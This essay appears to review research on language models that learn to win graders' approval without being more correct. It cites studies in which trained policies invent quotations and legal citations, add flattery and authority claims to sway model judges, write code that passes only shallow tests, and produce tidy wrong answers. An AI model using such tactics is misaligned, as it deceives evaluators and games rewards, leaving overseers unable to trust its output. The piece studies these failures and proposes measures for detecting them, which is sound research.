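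Fluency, the ease with which people process a statement, is often a good guide to its truth. Rolf Reber and Christian Unkelbach, whose analysis Nguyen cites, concluded that people do well to rely on it when they encounter more truths than falsehoods. That condition may hold for a grader marking easy arithmetic, but not for one marking problems that the policy usually gets wrong. Nguyen accepts that the feeling of clarity is useful. His argument requires only that the feeling can fail to match the facts, which tells us little about how often clear answers mislead.

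People who understand a subject can classify new cases quickly, see connections and produce explanations. A manipulator has the easier task of making people feel that they are doing these things, for just long enough that they stop looking for flaws. Nguyen compares this to building a Potemkin village, which needs façades but no houses. His main example is the conspiracy theory, in which a single secret plot explains every disagreement. An effective one even predicts that the press will attack it, so each attack looks like confirmation. Honest theorists have to fit their theories to the facts, which often makes the theories less satisfying.

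But dishonest writers face a difficulty too, since a wrong answer has to survive any check the grader makes, while a right one survives without special effort. Nguyen grants this for subjects with an obvious test, such as bridge-building, where a bad theory becomes apparent when the bridges fall down. He expects manipulation to be easiest in morals and aesthetics, which have no such test, and in matters like climate science, where lay people can't carry out the test themselves. Developers also tend to use judges for questions without an answer key, so the premise is strongest where the grader has the least to check an answer against.

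Readers can also learn to be suspicious. Nguyen recommends distrusting ideas that are a little too satisfying, as many people have learned to distrust food that is a little too delicious. When he buys alcohol, he assumes that a better label means a worse drink. This rule made him miss an excellent local rye for years, and he suspects that marketers are already responding with plain labels. A grader that stays fixed during training is in a worse position because it can't adjust as the policy adapts to it.

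Nguyen's other extended example is institutional scoring, which closely resembles the use of graders. Scores are easy to average, compare and cite, so they give their users a sense of command over a subject. At a university where he once worked, staff had to code test results under official learning outcomes. A database then linked those outcomes to the department's goals, and those goals to the university's core values, so good multiple-choice marks counted as evidence for all of them. Developers who watch an average reward rise during training could make the same mistake and stop asking what the grader rewards.

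### The developers' rules

In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic describes the values and behaviour it intends for its Claude models. It asks Claude to avoid deception, including deliberately creating false impressions through true statements or selective framing. Claude shouldn't exploit psychological weaknesses or bypass a person's rational agency, and it may appeal to emotion or self-interest only when the appeal is accurate and relevant. The constitution also suggests treating influence that Claude wouldn't be comfortable disclosing as a warning sign.

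The February 2025 edition of OpenAI's equivalent, the Model Spec, told models not to steer users toward an agenda of the model's own. Steering included tactics such as psychological manipulation, concealing relevant facts and selective emphasis. The Model Spec treated deliberately withholding information that would materially change a user's understanding as a kind of lying. It also asked models to express uncertainty where it mattered.

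Both documents cover people's reasoning and what the model is trying to do. Neither directly addresses whether a technique works better for true claims than for false ones, although the requirement that emotional appeals be accurate comes close. Both also describe what the company wants, which may differ from what training produces. Anthropic calls the constitution the final authority on its vision for Claude and warns that Claude's behaviour may not always match that vision. If a grader rewards a selective answer because it missed the omission, the reward works against the written rule.

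### Four test cases

These accounts agree about lies and about honest proofs. The following cases are less obvious:

- **Selective facts.** The recommendation lists the supplier's three real advantages and omits the late deliveries.
- **Accurate confidence.** A policy writes "90% sure" beside some answers and "30% sure" beside others, and it is right 90% and 30% of the time.
- **Rhetoric for a right answer.** The policy gives the jacket's price as 100 and adds the boast about retail experience.
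- **A neat gap.** A proof in numbered steps checks a few examples, and then one step states that the pattern continues.

| Account | Selective facts | Accurate confidence | Rhetoric for a right answer | A neat gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plato's distinction | Belief only | Belief only | Belief only | Belief only |
| Hidden influence | Objectionable | Acceptable | Acceptable | Objectionable |
| Favouring the truth | Objectionable | Acceptable | Objectionable | Objectionable |
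| Writer's intention | Depends on the aim | Acceptable | Depends on the aim | Depends on the aim |
| False clarity | Objectionable if the list seems complete | Acceptable | Unclear | Objectionable |
| Developers' rules | Objectionable if deliberate | Acceptable | Unclear | Objectionable if deliberate |

Plato's distinction is too coarse for this purpose. None of the four answers gives the grader knowledge of the conclusion, so the distinction puts an honest statement of confidence in the same class as a bluff. The intention account is too fine, because in three of the cases the answer alone doesn't contain enough information to reach a verdict.

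The supplier's list of advantages fails Alexander's test because nearly every supplier could list three. Such a list would help a bad supplier about as much as a good one, even though every item is true.

Expressing confidence is a legitimate way to persuade a grader only while the confidence is accurate. Suppose a policy answers 100 questions and labels half its answers 90% sure and half 30% sure. If the labels are accurate, 45 of the confident answers and 15 of the doubtful ones are right, for a total of 60 right and 40 wrong. A grader that accepts only the confident answers accepts 75% of the right answers and 12.5% of the wrong ones. Its discrimination, the difference between those rates, is 62.5 points. If the policy then learns to write "90% sure" every time, the grader accepts everything and its discrimination falls to zero. The wording of any one answer may not have changed, but its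 value as evidence depended on the policy's record, which a grader can't see from a single answer.

The accounts disagree most about rhetoric in support of 100, the correct price. The rhetoric is not hidden, and a writer who knows the price may sincerely want the grader to believe the truth. Nguyen distinguishes seduction from intimidation, which makes people uncomfortable about disagreeing, and the remark about retail experience is mildly intimidating in this sense. The remark fails Alexander's test because it would support 96 equally well. This seems harsh when the grader has ended up with a true belief, but less so in training, where rewarding the remark beside 100 makes it more likely to appear beside 96 as well.

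A neatly presented gap in a proof can lead to a true conclusion or a false one. The sum of the first n odd numbers is always n², and a weak proof might check that 1 = 1², 1 + 3 = 2² and 1 + 3 + 5 = 3², then state that the pattern continues. The same layout could be used to argue that n² + n + 41 is prime for every whole number n from 0 upward. The formula gives primes from n = 0 to n = 39, starting with 41, 43 and 47, but at n = 40 it gives 1,681, which is 41 × 41. Numbered steps can hide the unsupported step, but they could also make it easier for a more alert grader to find. Only a test with that grader would show which effect is stronger.

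### A working definition

The account based on favouring the truth suits graded answers best, because it requires no theory of what a policy intends or how a judge model reasons, and researchers can test it by comparing the acceptance rates of right and wrong answers. Persuasion is therefore illegitimate when it raises a grader's acceptance by means that work as well, or nearly as well, for wrong answers as for right ones. Means that work better for wrong answers are worse still.

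The word "nearly" leaves some cases open. Suppose a feature raises acceptance of right answers by 30 points and of wrong ones by 20. Discrimination improves by 10 points, but the grader also accepts many more errors. Whether the improvement is worth the extra errors depends on how much harm an accepted error does, which is much greater for a drug dose than for a jacket.

The definition also leaves out some of what is wrong with manipulating people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Tonya, who has decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back. A friend manipulates her into keeping to her decision. He may have been right to do it, but it would still have been better to help her without manipulation. Similarly, a human grader could object to being tricked into a belief even if it is true, and acceptance rates would not show this.

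The definition also doesn't apply where there is no ground truth. If a city asks whether to spend its money on a museum or a swimming pool, there may be no wrong answers to compare with right ones. A grader can still object that an answer hid the running costs or played on civic pride, but those objections depend on the other accounts of illegitimacy.

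## How trained answers win approval without being more correct

In several experiments where researchers knew the right answers, policies' scores rose while their accuracy stayed flat or fell. Some policies raised their scores by piling up legal jargon or inventing evidence, and others by writing short, tidy calculations that were wrong.

### Legal style without an answer

The crudest way to raise a score is to produce more of whatever the grader counts. Sahoo and Shenk (2026), in *Better Call Reward*, trained Qwen3-8B, an openly available model with about 8 billion parameters, on yes-or-no legal questions. Their reward formula counted citations (weight 1), legal terms (0.7) and words (0.3), each relative to the model's usual output before training, with no credit for correct answers.

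As expected, the average response grew from 107 words to 193, and the average number of legal terms rose from 0.09 to 1.08. On 320 test questions, accuracy fell from 50%, the rate expected from guessing, to 7.2%.

That fall happened mostly because the model stopped giving a final answer. Guessing would still have gotten about half of these legal questions right. The model was instructed to end with a line reading "Answer: Yes" or "Answer: No", but the share of responses with such a line fell from 90% to 10.9%. Responses were limited to 256 tokens, while the formula rewarded longer responses up to about 308 words, which is more than the limit allows. Many responses therefore probably hit the limit before they reached the last line. Sahoo and Shenk can't rule out that the model also learned to avoid committing itself, and suggest repeating the test with a higher limit. When the trained model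 did answer, it was right 65.7% of the time, compared with 55.6% before training, but the 65.7% comes from only about 35 answers.

The experiment is evidence of what training does when a grader scores style alone. A bare "Answer: Yes", which may be all a client needs, would have scored about −1.1, while the average response in the second half of training scored about 1.0. The experiment isn't evidence that legal style persuades people, because no person graded the responses and there was only one training run.

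Checking the form of the citations didn't help either. Sahoo and Shenk automatically tested whether case names looked plausible, and all 12 names in one set of responses passed. One was *Bowers v. Hardy*, which resembles the real case *Bowers v. Hardwick*. Only a search of a case database could separate real names from invented ones.

### Flattery, authority and other devices

Remarks that have nothing to do with a solution can change the score a model judge gives it. In *Can You Trick the Grader?*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested 14 judges on faulty mathematics solutions, adding remarks that used seven persuasive devices. They took up to 100 questions from each of six collections and had GPT-4o write solutions with deliberate mistakes, which people then reviewed. The judges scored each solution from 0 to 5, with and without an added remark. For four of the judges, the researchers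 counted in how many of the six collections each device raised the average score, which gives 24 cases per device.

| Device | Added remark | Cases with a higher score (of 24) | Average rise in those cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reciprocity | A reminder of the effort behind the solution | 23 | 2.34% |
| Consistency | A claim that the judge has approved such reasoning before | 22 | 3.55% |
| Identity | A claim that a judge built for logic will naturally agree | 20 | 2.33% |
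| Authority | A claim that an expert has validated the solution | 18 | 2.49% |
| Flattery | Praise for the judge's expertise | 16 | 1.21% |
| Majority | A claim that most people agree | 11 | 1.41% |
| Pity | A mention of difficult circumstances | 7 | 0.89% |

The last column leaves out the cases in which a device failed, so it overstates the typical effect. Among these four judges, the largest rise from a single device was 8%, when the consistency claim raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's average score on one set of competition problems from 3.88 to 4.19. Combining two devices raised the scores given by another judge, Qwen 2.5 14B, by up to 10.6%.

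Rhetorical devices lowered the average scores GPT-4o gave in 28 of the 42 combinations of device and collection, so Hwang and colleagues' conclusion that all the judges are vulnerable is a generous reading of its results. Claims of majority support lowered its scores on all six collections, by as much as 6.5%. Some devices did raise its scores, reciprocity most of all.

When the researchers told the judge, Qwen 2.5 14B, to ignore attempts at persuasion, some persuasive devices became less effective but others did not. Asking the judge to reason step by step tended to make it easier to sway, because the persuasive language ended up in its justification.

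The scores *without* any rhetoric are more worrying. GPT-3.5 Turbo gave the faulty solutions an average of 3.9 to 4.4 out of 5, depending on the collection, and GPT-4o gave them 2.6 to 3.3. Some of this may be fair partial credit for sensible steps. Even so, the 8% rise from rhetoric amounts to about 0.3 of a point, so a judge unaffected by all seven devices could still score wrong answers far too highly.

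The experiment also leaves half of the definition of illegitimate persuasion untested, because the researchers added the devices only to faulty solutions. The remarks contain no mathematics and would fit a correct solution equally well, but the experiment didn't measure whether they would raise its score as much. The researchers also wrote the devices themselves, so the results show that some judges reward them, but not whether a policy would learn them in training.

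### Arguments that misled people

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) ran the first systematic test of whether standard reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) makes a policy better at misleading human evaluators without anyone intending it.

The experiments used two tasks with known answers. In the first, the policy read a passage, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. The passages came from QuALITY, a collection of texts averaging about 5,000 tokens. In the second, the policy wrote a program to solve a problem from the APPS collection. Each problem came with 34 tests on average, and the program counted as correct only if it passed all of them.

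For the reading task, the researchers trained one policy against a reward model built from human judgments of similar arguments. They trained another against a general reward model built from the choices of visitors to Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots. For programming, the reward was 1 if a program passed the two simplest tests and 0 otherwise. This imitates how people check programs, since evaluators in a pilot study wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program.

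The researchers then hired 35 people to judge the reading answers, giving them the passage and three minutes for each answer. Ten students who had experience with the programming language Python judged the programs. They had ten minutes for each program and could run the code on their own tests. Neither group knew whether an answer was produced before or after training, and both earned more money for correct verdicts.

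| Task and reward | Change in approval (points) | False-positive rate before | False-positive rate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | +6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | +14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. The false-positive rate rose by 24.1 points on reading with the task-specific reward and by 18.3 points on programming. Both figures cover only questions that the policy got wrong before and after training, so the increases don't come from a change in which questions it got wrong. With the task-specific reward, evaluators' overall error rate on reading rose from 42.9% to 58.5%, above the 50% expected from random guessing.

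The evaluators were diligent. They used their full three minutes on answers to the reading task both times, and spent slightly longer on the trained policy's programs (558 seconds on average, against 540). Their written reasons help explain what went wrong.

Much of the trained answers' persuasiveness came from their evidence. The policy invented quotations and facts both before and after training, but the earlier ones were often irrelevant or nonsensical, while the later ones fitted the claim. One question asked whether the Belphins, characters in a science fiction story, were robots or aliens. Both versions wrongly answered aliens. The earlier version quoted a line that proved nothing, and the evaluator noticed. The trained version picked out lines about coming from beyond the stars, and the evaluator accepted them as the evidence needed.

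The trained policy also contradicted itself less. Before training, an argument might defend one option at length and then switch to the other, which helped evaluators reject wrong answers. After training, arguments for wrong answers tended to defend the same option throughout, and their faulty claims about cause and effect were harder to spot.

On programming tasks, evaluators approved the trained policy's programs more often even though they were harder to read. Its wrong programs had fewer separate, named functions and more tangled logic, so evaluators gave up on reading them and relied on tests. For one problem, the program from before training passed 58.3% of the full set of tests, and its clear structure made the mistake easy to find. The trained policy's program passed only 26.8% of the full set, but it passed every test the evaluators wrote. The trained policy's programs also avoided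 the errors people look for first, such as reading past the end of a list.

As a control, Wen and colleagues trained policies on true correctness. Accuracy improved, approval rose only slightly or fell, and the false-positive rate rose much less. On the reading task, this training did not reward policies for explaining their answers well, and evaluators often chose "not sure".

### Missing pages in the reading task

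The reading result needs a large qualification. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that the training setup cut the input to 482 tokens, a small fraction of most stories. They used GPT-4o to check whether the remaining text was enough to settle each question, and for about 86–88% of the examples it wasn't. The reward models were not given any of the story and scored the argument using only the question and the two options.

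In this setup, the policy usually couldn't determine the right answer and the grader couldn't check it, so almost the only way to raise the score was to make answers more convincing, whether or not they were correct. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original training, the policy gave the same letter about 98% of the time.

They then repaired the experiment with the general reward model by using a newer policy model that had room for the whole story and giving the reward model the full text too. Accuracy rose along with the reward during training, from 49% to 72%. When they kept the newer model but removed the text again, accuracy stayed close to chance. It no longer fell as the reward rose, though, so the choice of model seems to matter as well.

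According to Chandna and colleagues, the original researchers defended the missing text as part of the design, since people who grade long documents don't have time to read everything either. Grading under that limit is reasonable to study, but the 2024 paper doesn't mention it and presents the training as ordinary practice. Its effect sizes for reading therefore shouldn't be taken as typical of RLHF.

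The human measurements still hold, because evaluators had the passage and accepted more of the trained policy's wrong answers. Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the human evaluation, so nobody knows how persuasive the repaired policy's remaining errors would be. The programming result is also more reliable, because the setup cut off only about a third of the problem descriptions, though it also limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code.

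Later work supports the general finding without relying on that setup. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that after RLHF more than 80% of a model's responses earned the top satisfaction rating, but empty rhetoric, weasel words and unverified claims became more common, as did paltering, the use of true statements to mislead. Kenton and colleagues trained a policy alone against a weaker judge, and its reward rose while its accuracy and the judge's agreement with the truth fell. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), Liu, Yu and colleagues trained policies against judges that reason before they score, and the policies learned to write outputs that deceived stronger judges too.

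Explanations can lead people to accept more wrong answers even without such training. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) found that people accepted more of a model's answers when they saw its reasoning or an explanation written afterward, although only half the answers were right. Explanations that covered both the merits and the faults of an answer led to the least misplaced trust.

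### Errors that needed no rhetoric

All the persuasion described so far leaves a trace in the wording or structure, such as a compliment, a made-up quotation or tangled nested loops. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) describes a policy whose errors became more acceptable while its answers became shorter and stayed cleanly structured.

The main experiment used GSM8K, a collection of grade-school math problems, and Qwen3-4B, a small open model that served as both policy and judge. As policy, it wrote four answers to each training question. As judge, it scored those answers without access to the answer key. Zhou then paired accepted answers with rejected ones and used direct preference optimization (DPO) to train the model to prefer the accepted ones. A separate check compared each final answer with the key, but neither the policy nor the judge had access to the result.

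Zhou deliberately kept accuracy low by switching off the policy's usual private reasoning and requiring a final answer and a brief trace in a fixed format. Before training, the policy got 20.9% of the 1,319 test problems right, and the judge accepted 71.6% of its answers. After two rounds of training, the judge accepted an average of 93.8% over three runs, while accuracy was 20.2%.

In the run that Zhou reports in most detail, the share of wrong answers that the judge accepted rose from 65.1% to 90.6% with training. Discrimination, the gap between the judge's acceptance rates for right and wrong answers, fell from 31 points to 6. These figures imply that the judge accepted about 96% of right answers both before and after training. Nearly all the gain in acceptance therefore went to wrong answers, though right answers had little room to gain.

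The judge hadn't simply become more lenient. When Zhou froze the original judge and gave it answers from before and after training, it also accepted far more of the later errors. Preference training in itself wasn't the cause either. When Zhou rewarded agreement with the answer key instead, accuracy rose by about three points and the gap between acceptance and accuracy barely changed.

Judge models from other developers also accepted more of the wrong answers after training. The false-positive rate of Llama-3.1-8B rose from 48% to 57%, and that of Gemma-3-12B from 76% to 92%. Even a panel that required approval from all three judges accepted 55% of the wrong answers, up from 44% before training. Training the policy against the panel raised the panel's false-positive rate to 73%.

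Zhou gives a proof that voting doesn't help. It assumes that all the judges are more likely to accept an answer the more plausible it looks. An answer that looks plausible enough to convince every judge will then pass under any rule that accepts unanimous choices, whether the rule needs one vote, a majority or all of them. The proof wouldn't apply to a judge that checked something other than plausibility.

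Training can make answers more persuasive without adding any persuasive language. As a simplified example, suppose a policy gets 20 math problems in 100 right. In 40 it makes a kind of mistake that the judge notices, and in the other 40 a kind that the judge misses, so the judge accepts 60 answers. Training makes the noticeable mistakes rarer, but the policy gets no better at mathematics, so it makes the other kind instead. Eventually the judge accepts all 100 answers, though still only 20 are right. No answer contains a boast or an appeal, and each one, read alone, looks like an honest attempt.

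The tidy 96 in the jacket problem is a mistake of this kind. Removing rhetoric from the policy's output would not change that answer, which consists of three plain sentences and a correct multiplication. Removing rhetoric may well be worthwhile, because it takes away one way of misleading a grader, but a plainly written answer can still persuade through the particular error it makes.

Zhou's evidence for plainness is fairly thin. Shorter answers can't have won by padding, but they could still contain some verbal cue that makes judges more likely to accept them. In a repeat with Gemma-3-12B as the policy, the judge's acceptance rate jumped in three of five runs and didn't rise in the other two. Outputs became longer in the three runs where acceptance jumped, so evidently neither brevity nor length explains the higher acceptance.

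### Room for error

The gap between acceptance and accuracy has a ceiling. Let a be the policy's accuracy, with ρ⁺ and ρ⁻ again the judge's false-positive and false-negative rates. The judge accepts a(1 − ρ⁻) of all answers correctly and (1 − a)ρ⁺ wrongly. Subtracting a from the total gives

gap = (1 − a)ρ⁺ − aρ⁻.

No judge can accept more than 100% of answers, so ρ⁺ can't exceed 1 and the gap can't exceed 1 − a. This bound is almost trivial, but developers can use it to see where a large gap is possible. Zhou's results come near the bound when accuracy is low.

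| Setting | Accuracy before training | Ceiling on the gap | Gap after training | False-positive rate after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B model, reasoning off | 20.9% | 79.1 points | 73.5 points | 90.6% |
| 8B model, reasoning off | 32.0% | 68.0 points | 62.0 points | 93.0% |
| 4B model, reasoning on | 83.6% | 16.4 points | 8.6 points | 54.0% |

With reasoning on, the gap almost vanishes. The problem is therefore partly an artefact of switching reasoning off, which nobody would do when deploying a policy on grade-school arithmetic. But the gap was small because there were few errors, not because the judge was good at catching them. As the last column shows, the judge still accepted more than half of the wrong answers.

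On harder problems, the same model may get most answers wrong even without a handicap. With reasoning on, a smaller Qwen model solved about 30% of recent programming problems. When it judged its own programs before any training, it accepted 44.5% of the wrong ones. Zhou then had the judge choose the best of 16 attempts at each problem, which puts pressure on the judge without changing the policy. The gap grew from 20 points to 59, while the chosen programs were hardly more likely to work. In a different setting, Lyu, Zhao and Qin's *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) found that policies learned to win over model judges with answers that had no real content, but only on hard problems.

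### A judge that answers first

The judge in Zhou's main experiment was a 4B model that solved 93% of the problems on its own, yet it approved wrong answers to them when it saw those answers first. This happened even though it was instructed to solve each problem independently. Zhou also tried a firmer prompt, instructing the judge to recompute the answer before scoring and to reject if uncertain, but the false-positive rate was still 71.9% on a sample of 128 problems.

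A small change in procedure reduced it to 1.2%. The judge could still see the policy's answer, but had to write its own before comparing the two, and accepted the policy's only if they matched. Hiding the policy's answer altogether worked about equally well on the full test set, where the judge accepted 97% of right answers and about 1% of wrong ones.

A judge that solves the problem independently will accept a wrong answer only when it makes the same mistake itself, so its false-positive rate can't exceed its own error rate, here about 7%. The 71.9% rate is about ten times that limit, which suggests that the answer on the page influenced the judge's supposed recalculation.

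When Zhou used the hidden-answer version as the training reward, the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers, and no gap opened between approval and correctness. The policy didn't learn to mislead the better grader, but it didn't learn more mathematics from it either, since accuracy stayed roughly flat.

This procedure ignores the policy's working. The judge uses its own answer as an answer key, so a bare number would do as well as a careful explanation. That suits problems with a single final answer that the judge can find unaided, but those are also the problems where a grader least needs a legible answer. On the programming problems, where the judge chose among 16 attempts, writing its own solution first reduced an 8B judge's gap from 38 points to 23. For a 1.7B judge, whose own solutions were mostly wrong, the gap grew from 59 points to 64.

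## Testing whether an explanation helps a grader tell right from wrong

To test whether numbered steps make a model's answers more legible or only more convincing, developers can take answers whose correctness they know, rewrite each one in numbered steps without changing its conclusion, and give both versions to the same grader. If the grader accepts more of the right answers and fewer of the wrong ones when they are numbered, the steps have made errors easier to see. If it accepts more of both the right and the wrong answers, the steps may only have made it more lenient.

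Leniency is hard to measure because a grader that relaxes its standards rarely accepts as many extra wrong answers as extra right ones. The gap between its acceptance rates for right and wrong answers can therefore change even when its ability to tell them apart stays the same.

### Sensitivity and threshold

A grader's accuracy depends both on how well it can tell right answers from wrong ones and on how readily it accepts answers. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out faint signals, measures the two separately. It assumes that the grader rates each answer's soundness on a scale and accepts those above some threshold. Right answers tend to be rated higher than wrong ones, but the ratings of each group form a bell curve, and the two curves overlap. The distance between their peaks, in standard deviations, is the grader's sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime").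 Lowering the threshold makes the grader accept more right answers and more wrong ones, but doesn't change d′.

Researchers can calculate d′ from two acceptance rates:

d′ = z(acceptance rate on right answers) − z(false-positive rate).

Here z converts a share into standard deviations from the middle of a bell curve, so z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. A grader that accepts 84% of right answers and 16% of wrong ones has a d′ of about 2. A grader that accepts the same share of right and wrong answers has a d′ of 0.

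Suppose a grader accepts 70% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones, and we rewrite those answers in three ways.

| Version | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Discrimination | d′ | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 70% | 40% | 30 points | 0.78 | 0.64 |
| Rewrite X | 90% | 20% | 70 points | 2.12 | 0.76 |
| Rewrite Y | 90% | 80% | 10 points | 0.44 | 0.88 |
| Rewrite Z | 84% | 59% | 25 points | 0.77 | 0.79 |

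The last column is the average score of a policy that is right 80% of the time and earns 1 for each accepted answer. For the original version, that is 0.8 × 0.70 + 0.2 × 0.40 = 0.64.

Rewrite X makes the answers more legible. The grader accepts more right answers and half as many wrong ones, and d′ nearly triples. Rewrite Y makes the answers more persuasive instead. The grader accepts as many extra right answers as it does with X, but the number of wrong answers it accepts doubles, and it becomes worse at telling right from wrong.

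Rewrite Z looks mildly harmful because discrimination falls by 5 points, but d′ has hardly changed. The grader distinguishes right answers from wrong ones about as well as before, but has lowered its threshold for accepting them. Leniency can also make a rewrite look helpful. A very strict grader with the original d′ might accept 19% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones, a gap of 14 points. If a flattering phrase raised those rates to 70% and 40%, the gap would grow to 30 points, even though the phrase carried no information. Calculating d′ as well helps identify features that seem to favor right answers but only make an overly strict grader more lenient. Discrimination still matters because it governs how strongly training pushes a policy toward right answers. d′ also assumes two bell curves of equal width, and a single pair of rates is not enough to check that assumption.

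Discouragingly, training against this grader gives the policy a reward of 0.12 for learning X and 0.24 for learning Y. The two rewrites do equally well on right answers, so Y's whole advantage comes from getting the grader to accept 60 more of every 100 wrong answers than X does.

The incentive is worse for weaker policies. If the policy is right half the time, X leaves its average score unchanged at 0.55. If it is right 20% of the time, X lowers its score from 0.46 to 0.34, while Y raises it to 0.82. A policy that is mostly wrong lowers its score by becoming easier to check, unless it can identify which of its answers are right and write only those legibly.

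### Longer accounts and stricter judges

Real graders' thresholds do shift, sometimes toward strictness. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had five language models judge restaurant recommendations in 19 tasks built from Yelp reviews. Each request listed several criteria. The right recommendation met all of them, the wrong one failed exactly one, and the reviews provided always included one that exposed the failure. The researchers kept the recommendation and reviews fixed and varied only the account of how the recommending assistant had supposedly checked its work. The versions ranged from no account to one with eight steps, including a claimed recheck of the criterion that the wrong recommendation failed.

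The longest account made the judges harsher. When the reviews weren't labeled by restaurant, the judges accepted about 1% of wrong recommendations without an account and none with the longest one, but their acceptance of right recommendations fell from 61% to 40%. Accuracy dropped from 80% to 70%, but d′ rose from 2.42 to 2.68, so the judges had become more suspicious but no worse at telling right recommendations from wrong ones.

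About 60% of the reasons the judges gave for rejecting right recommendations were that they couldn't tell which restaurant a review was about. Labelling the reviews eliminated that complaint. But three of the five judges still rejected more right recommendations as the account grew longer, apparently because each claim of diligence gave them another thing to demand proof of.

Two features of the experiment limit what we can conclude from it about persuasion. Almost no wrong recommendations were accepted, so d′ depends heavily on the correction for rates of exactly 0% or 100%, and we can call it only approximately unchanged. The faults were also easy to see in the reviews. An explanation that can't hide an obvious fault might still hide one that takes work to find, like the error in the tidy answer of 96.

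### Judging the bare answer first

A grader who reaches the right verdict after reading an explanation might have reached it anyway. Casolin, Salim and Newell (2024), in *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance*, criticise earlier research for ignoring this. When someone agrees with wrong advice, researchers can't tell whether the advice changed their mind unless they know what the person thought beforehand. In their study of 274 people, no style of explanation led to better use of an AI's advice than the advice alone. Explanations with examples seemed to make the AI easier to interpret, but people who saw them relied more on wrong advice.

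Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, build the unaided judgment into a score for justifications, called v_bal, short for balanced verifiability. A grader first judges the bare answer. This sorts the answers into four groups:

- wrong answers that the grader accepted
- wrong answers that it caught
- right answers that it rejected
- right answers that it accepted

The grader then judges each answer with its justification, and v_bal is the equally weighted average of its accuracy in the four groups. A good justification should correct the grader's wrong judgments and preserve its right ones.

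Equal weighting matters when a model is usually right. If 90% of a model's answers are correct, a grader that accepts everything is 90% accurate, but its v_bal is 0.5 because it misjudges both groups of wrong answers, which carry half the weight. If each acceptance rate is the plain average of its two groups, v_bal equals (1 + discrimination)/2. Like discrimination, it therefore has the weakness that a shift in the grader's threshold can raise or lower it.

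Zhu and colleagues used three small commercial models as judges, on 200 questions from each of five sets of math and factual questions. The judges could reason briefly before giving a verdict on an answer alone, but had to respond immediately when they also saw the justification. A judge may therefore have changed its verdict because it couldn't reason first, rather than because of the justification.

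The researchers chose this arrangement because it came closest to how people behaved. They had recruited 19 university students to judge answers to competition mathematics problems. Each student saw 8 answers without justifications and 8 with them, had up to four minutes for each, and could not use scratch paper. Accuracy was 83.6% without justifications and 80.9% with them. The difference is about four judgments out of 152, so it is safest to conclude that the justifications made no clear difference. These students may have needed less help than most people, because they had first passed a test of judging model-written solutions.

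The judge models gained much more. Without reasoning of their own, they correctly judged 55.0% of bare answers and 84.8% of answers with justifications. Their agreement with the students on answers with justifications was 0.50, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The researchers call this high, though it is moderate by the usual rules of thumb.

### Training that made errors harder to catch

Zhu and colleagues used the score to track two open models, Tulu 3.1 and OLMo 2, through their training. One stage teaches a model to imitate example answers, and the next is preference training with DPO. The table gives the judges' accuracy on Tulu's answers before and after the preference stage, for easy problems (GSM8K) and hard ones (MATH500).

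| Answers | GSM8K, before | GSM8K, after | MATH500, before | MATH500, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong, accepted when bare | 71.7% | 60.2% | 62.6% | 60.2% |
| Wrong, caught when bare | 87.2% | 82.4% | 89.9% | 84.7% |
| Right, rejected when bare | 87.2% | 88.9% | 62.6% | 75.4% |
| Right, accepted when bare | 95.5% | 97.7% | 86.9% | 91.3% |
| v_bal | 0.854 | 0.823 | 0.755 | 0.779 |

After preference training, judges' accuracy on wrong answers fell in 14 of 16 comparisons across the two models and four collections of questions. Their accuracy on right answers rose in 14 of 16, and v_bal fell on GSM8K but rose everywhere else. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the training makes errors harder to detect, probably because more fluent prose removes the cues that give a mistake away. But since the judges generally accepted more answers, both right and wrong, a large part of the change is likely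 to be a lower threshold for acceptance. That still means they catch fewer errors, but it's a different problem from being less able to tell right answers from wrong ones.

The comparison also doesn't hold correctness fixed. Tulu's accuracy on GSM8K rose from 66% to 82% during the preference stage, so its later mistakes were on different and probably harder problems. Wen and colleagues avoided this by counting only questions that the policy got wrong both times. The GSM8K figures are also noisy. The paper reports how accurately judges assessed wrong answers that they had accepted when shown no explanation. For the finished Tulu model, separate analyses give this accuracy as 66%, 51% and 42%, a wider spread than the drop that the paper attributes to preference training.

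The same caution applies to the finding that more accurate models have lower v_bal. DeepSeek-V3 had a v_bal of only 0.567 on MATH500, but it was wrong on just 1.5% of the problems, so half of that score depends on the handful of errors that a very strong model still made. Llama 4 Maverick, at 90% accuracy, had the highest v_bal of the seven models on MATH500.

### Rewriting the same answers

Rewriting experiments are a fairer test because the conclusions stay the same. Zhu and colleagues had a model rewrite justifications as numbered steps, in formal prose, or in simpler and shorter language. On GSM8K, all three styles lowered v_bal by 0.015 to 0.080 for all three models that wrote the answers. On MATH500, the changes ranged from −0.017 to +0.030. The simpler language lowered v_bal the most on GSM8K, which suggests that plainer text is not always easier to check.

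Expressing doubt didn't help much either. The researchers ranked answers by the model's confidence and rewrote the least confident ones to sound uncertain. If confidence tracked correctness, hedging only some of the answers should have worked better than hedging all or none. But in most cases hedging all or none worked best, and the gain was usually below 0.02.

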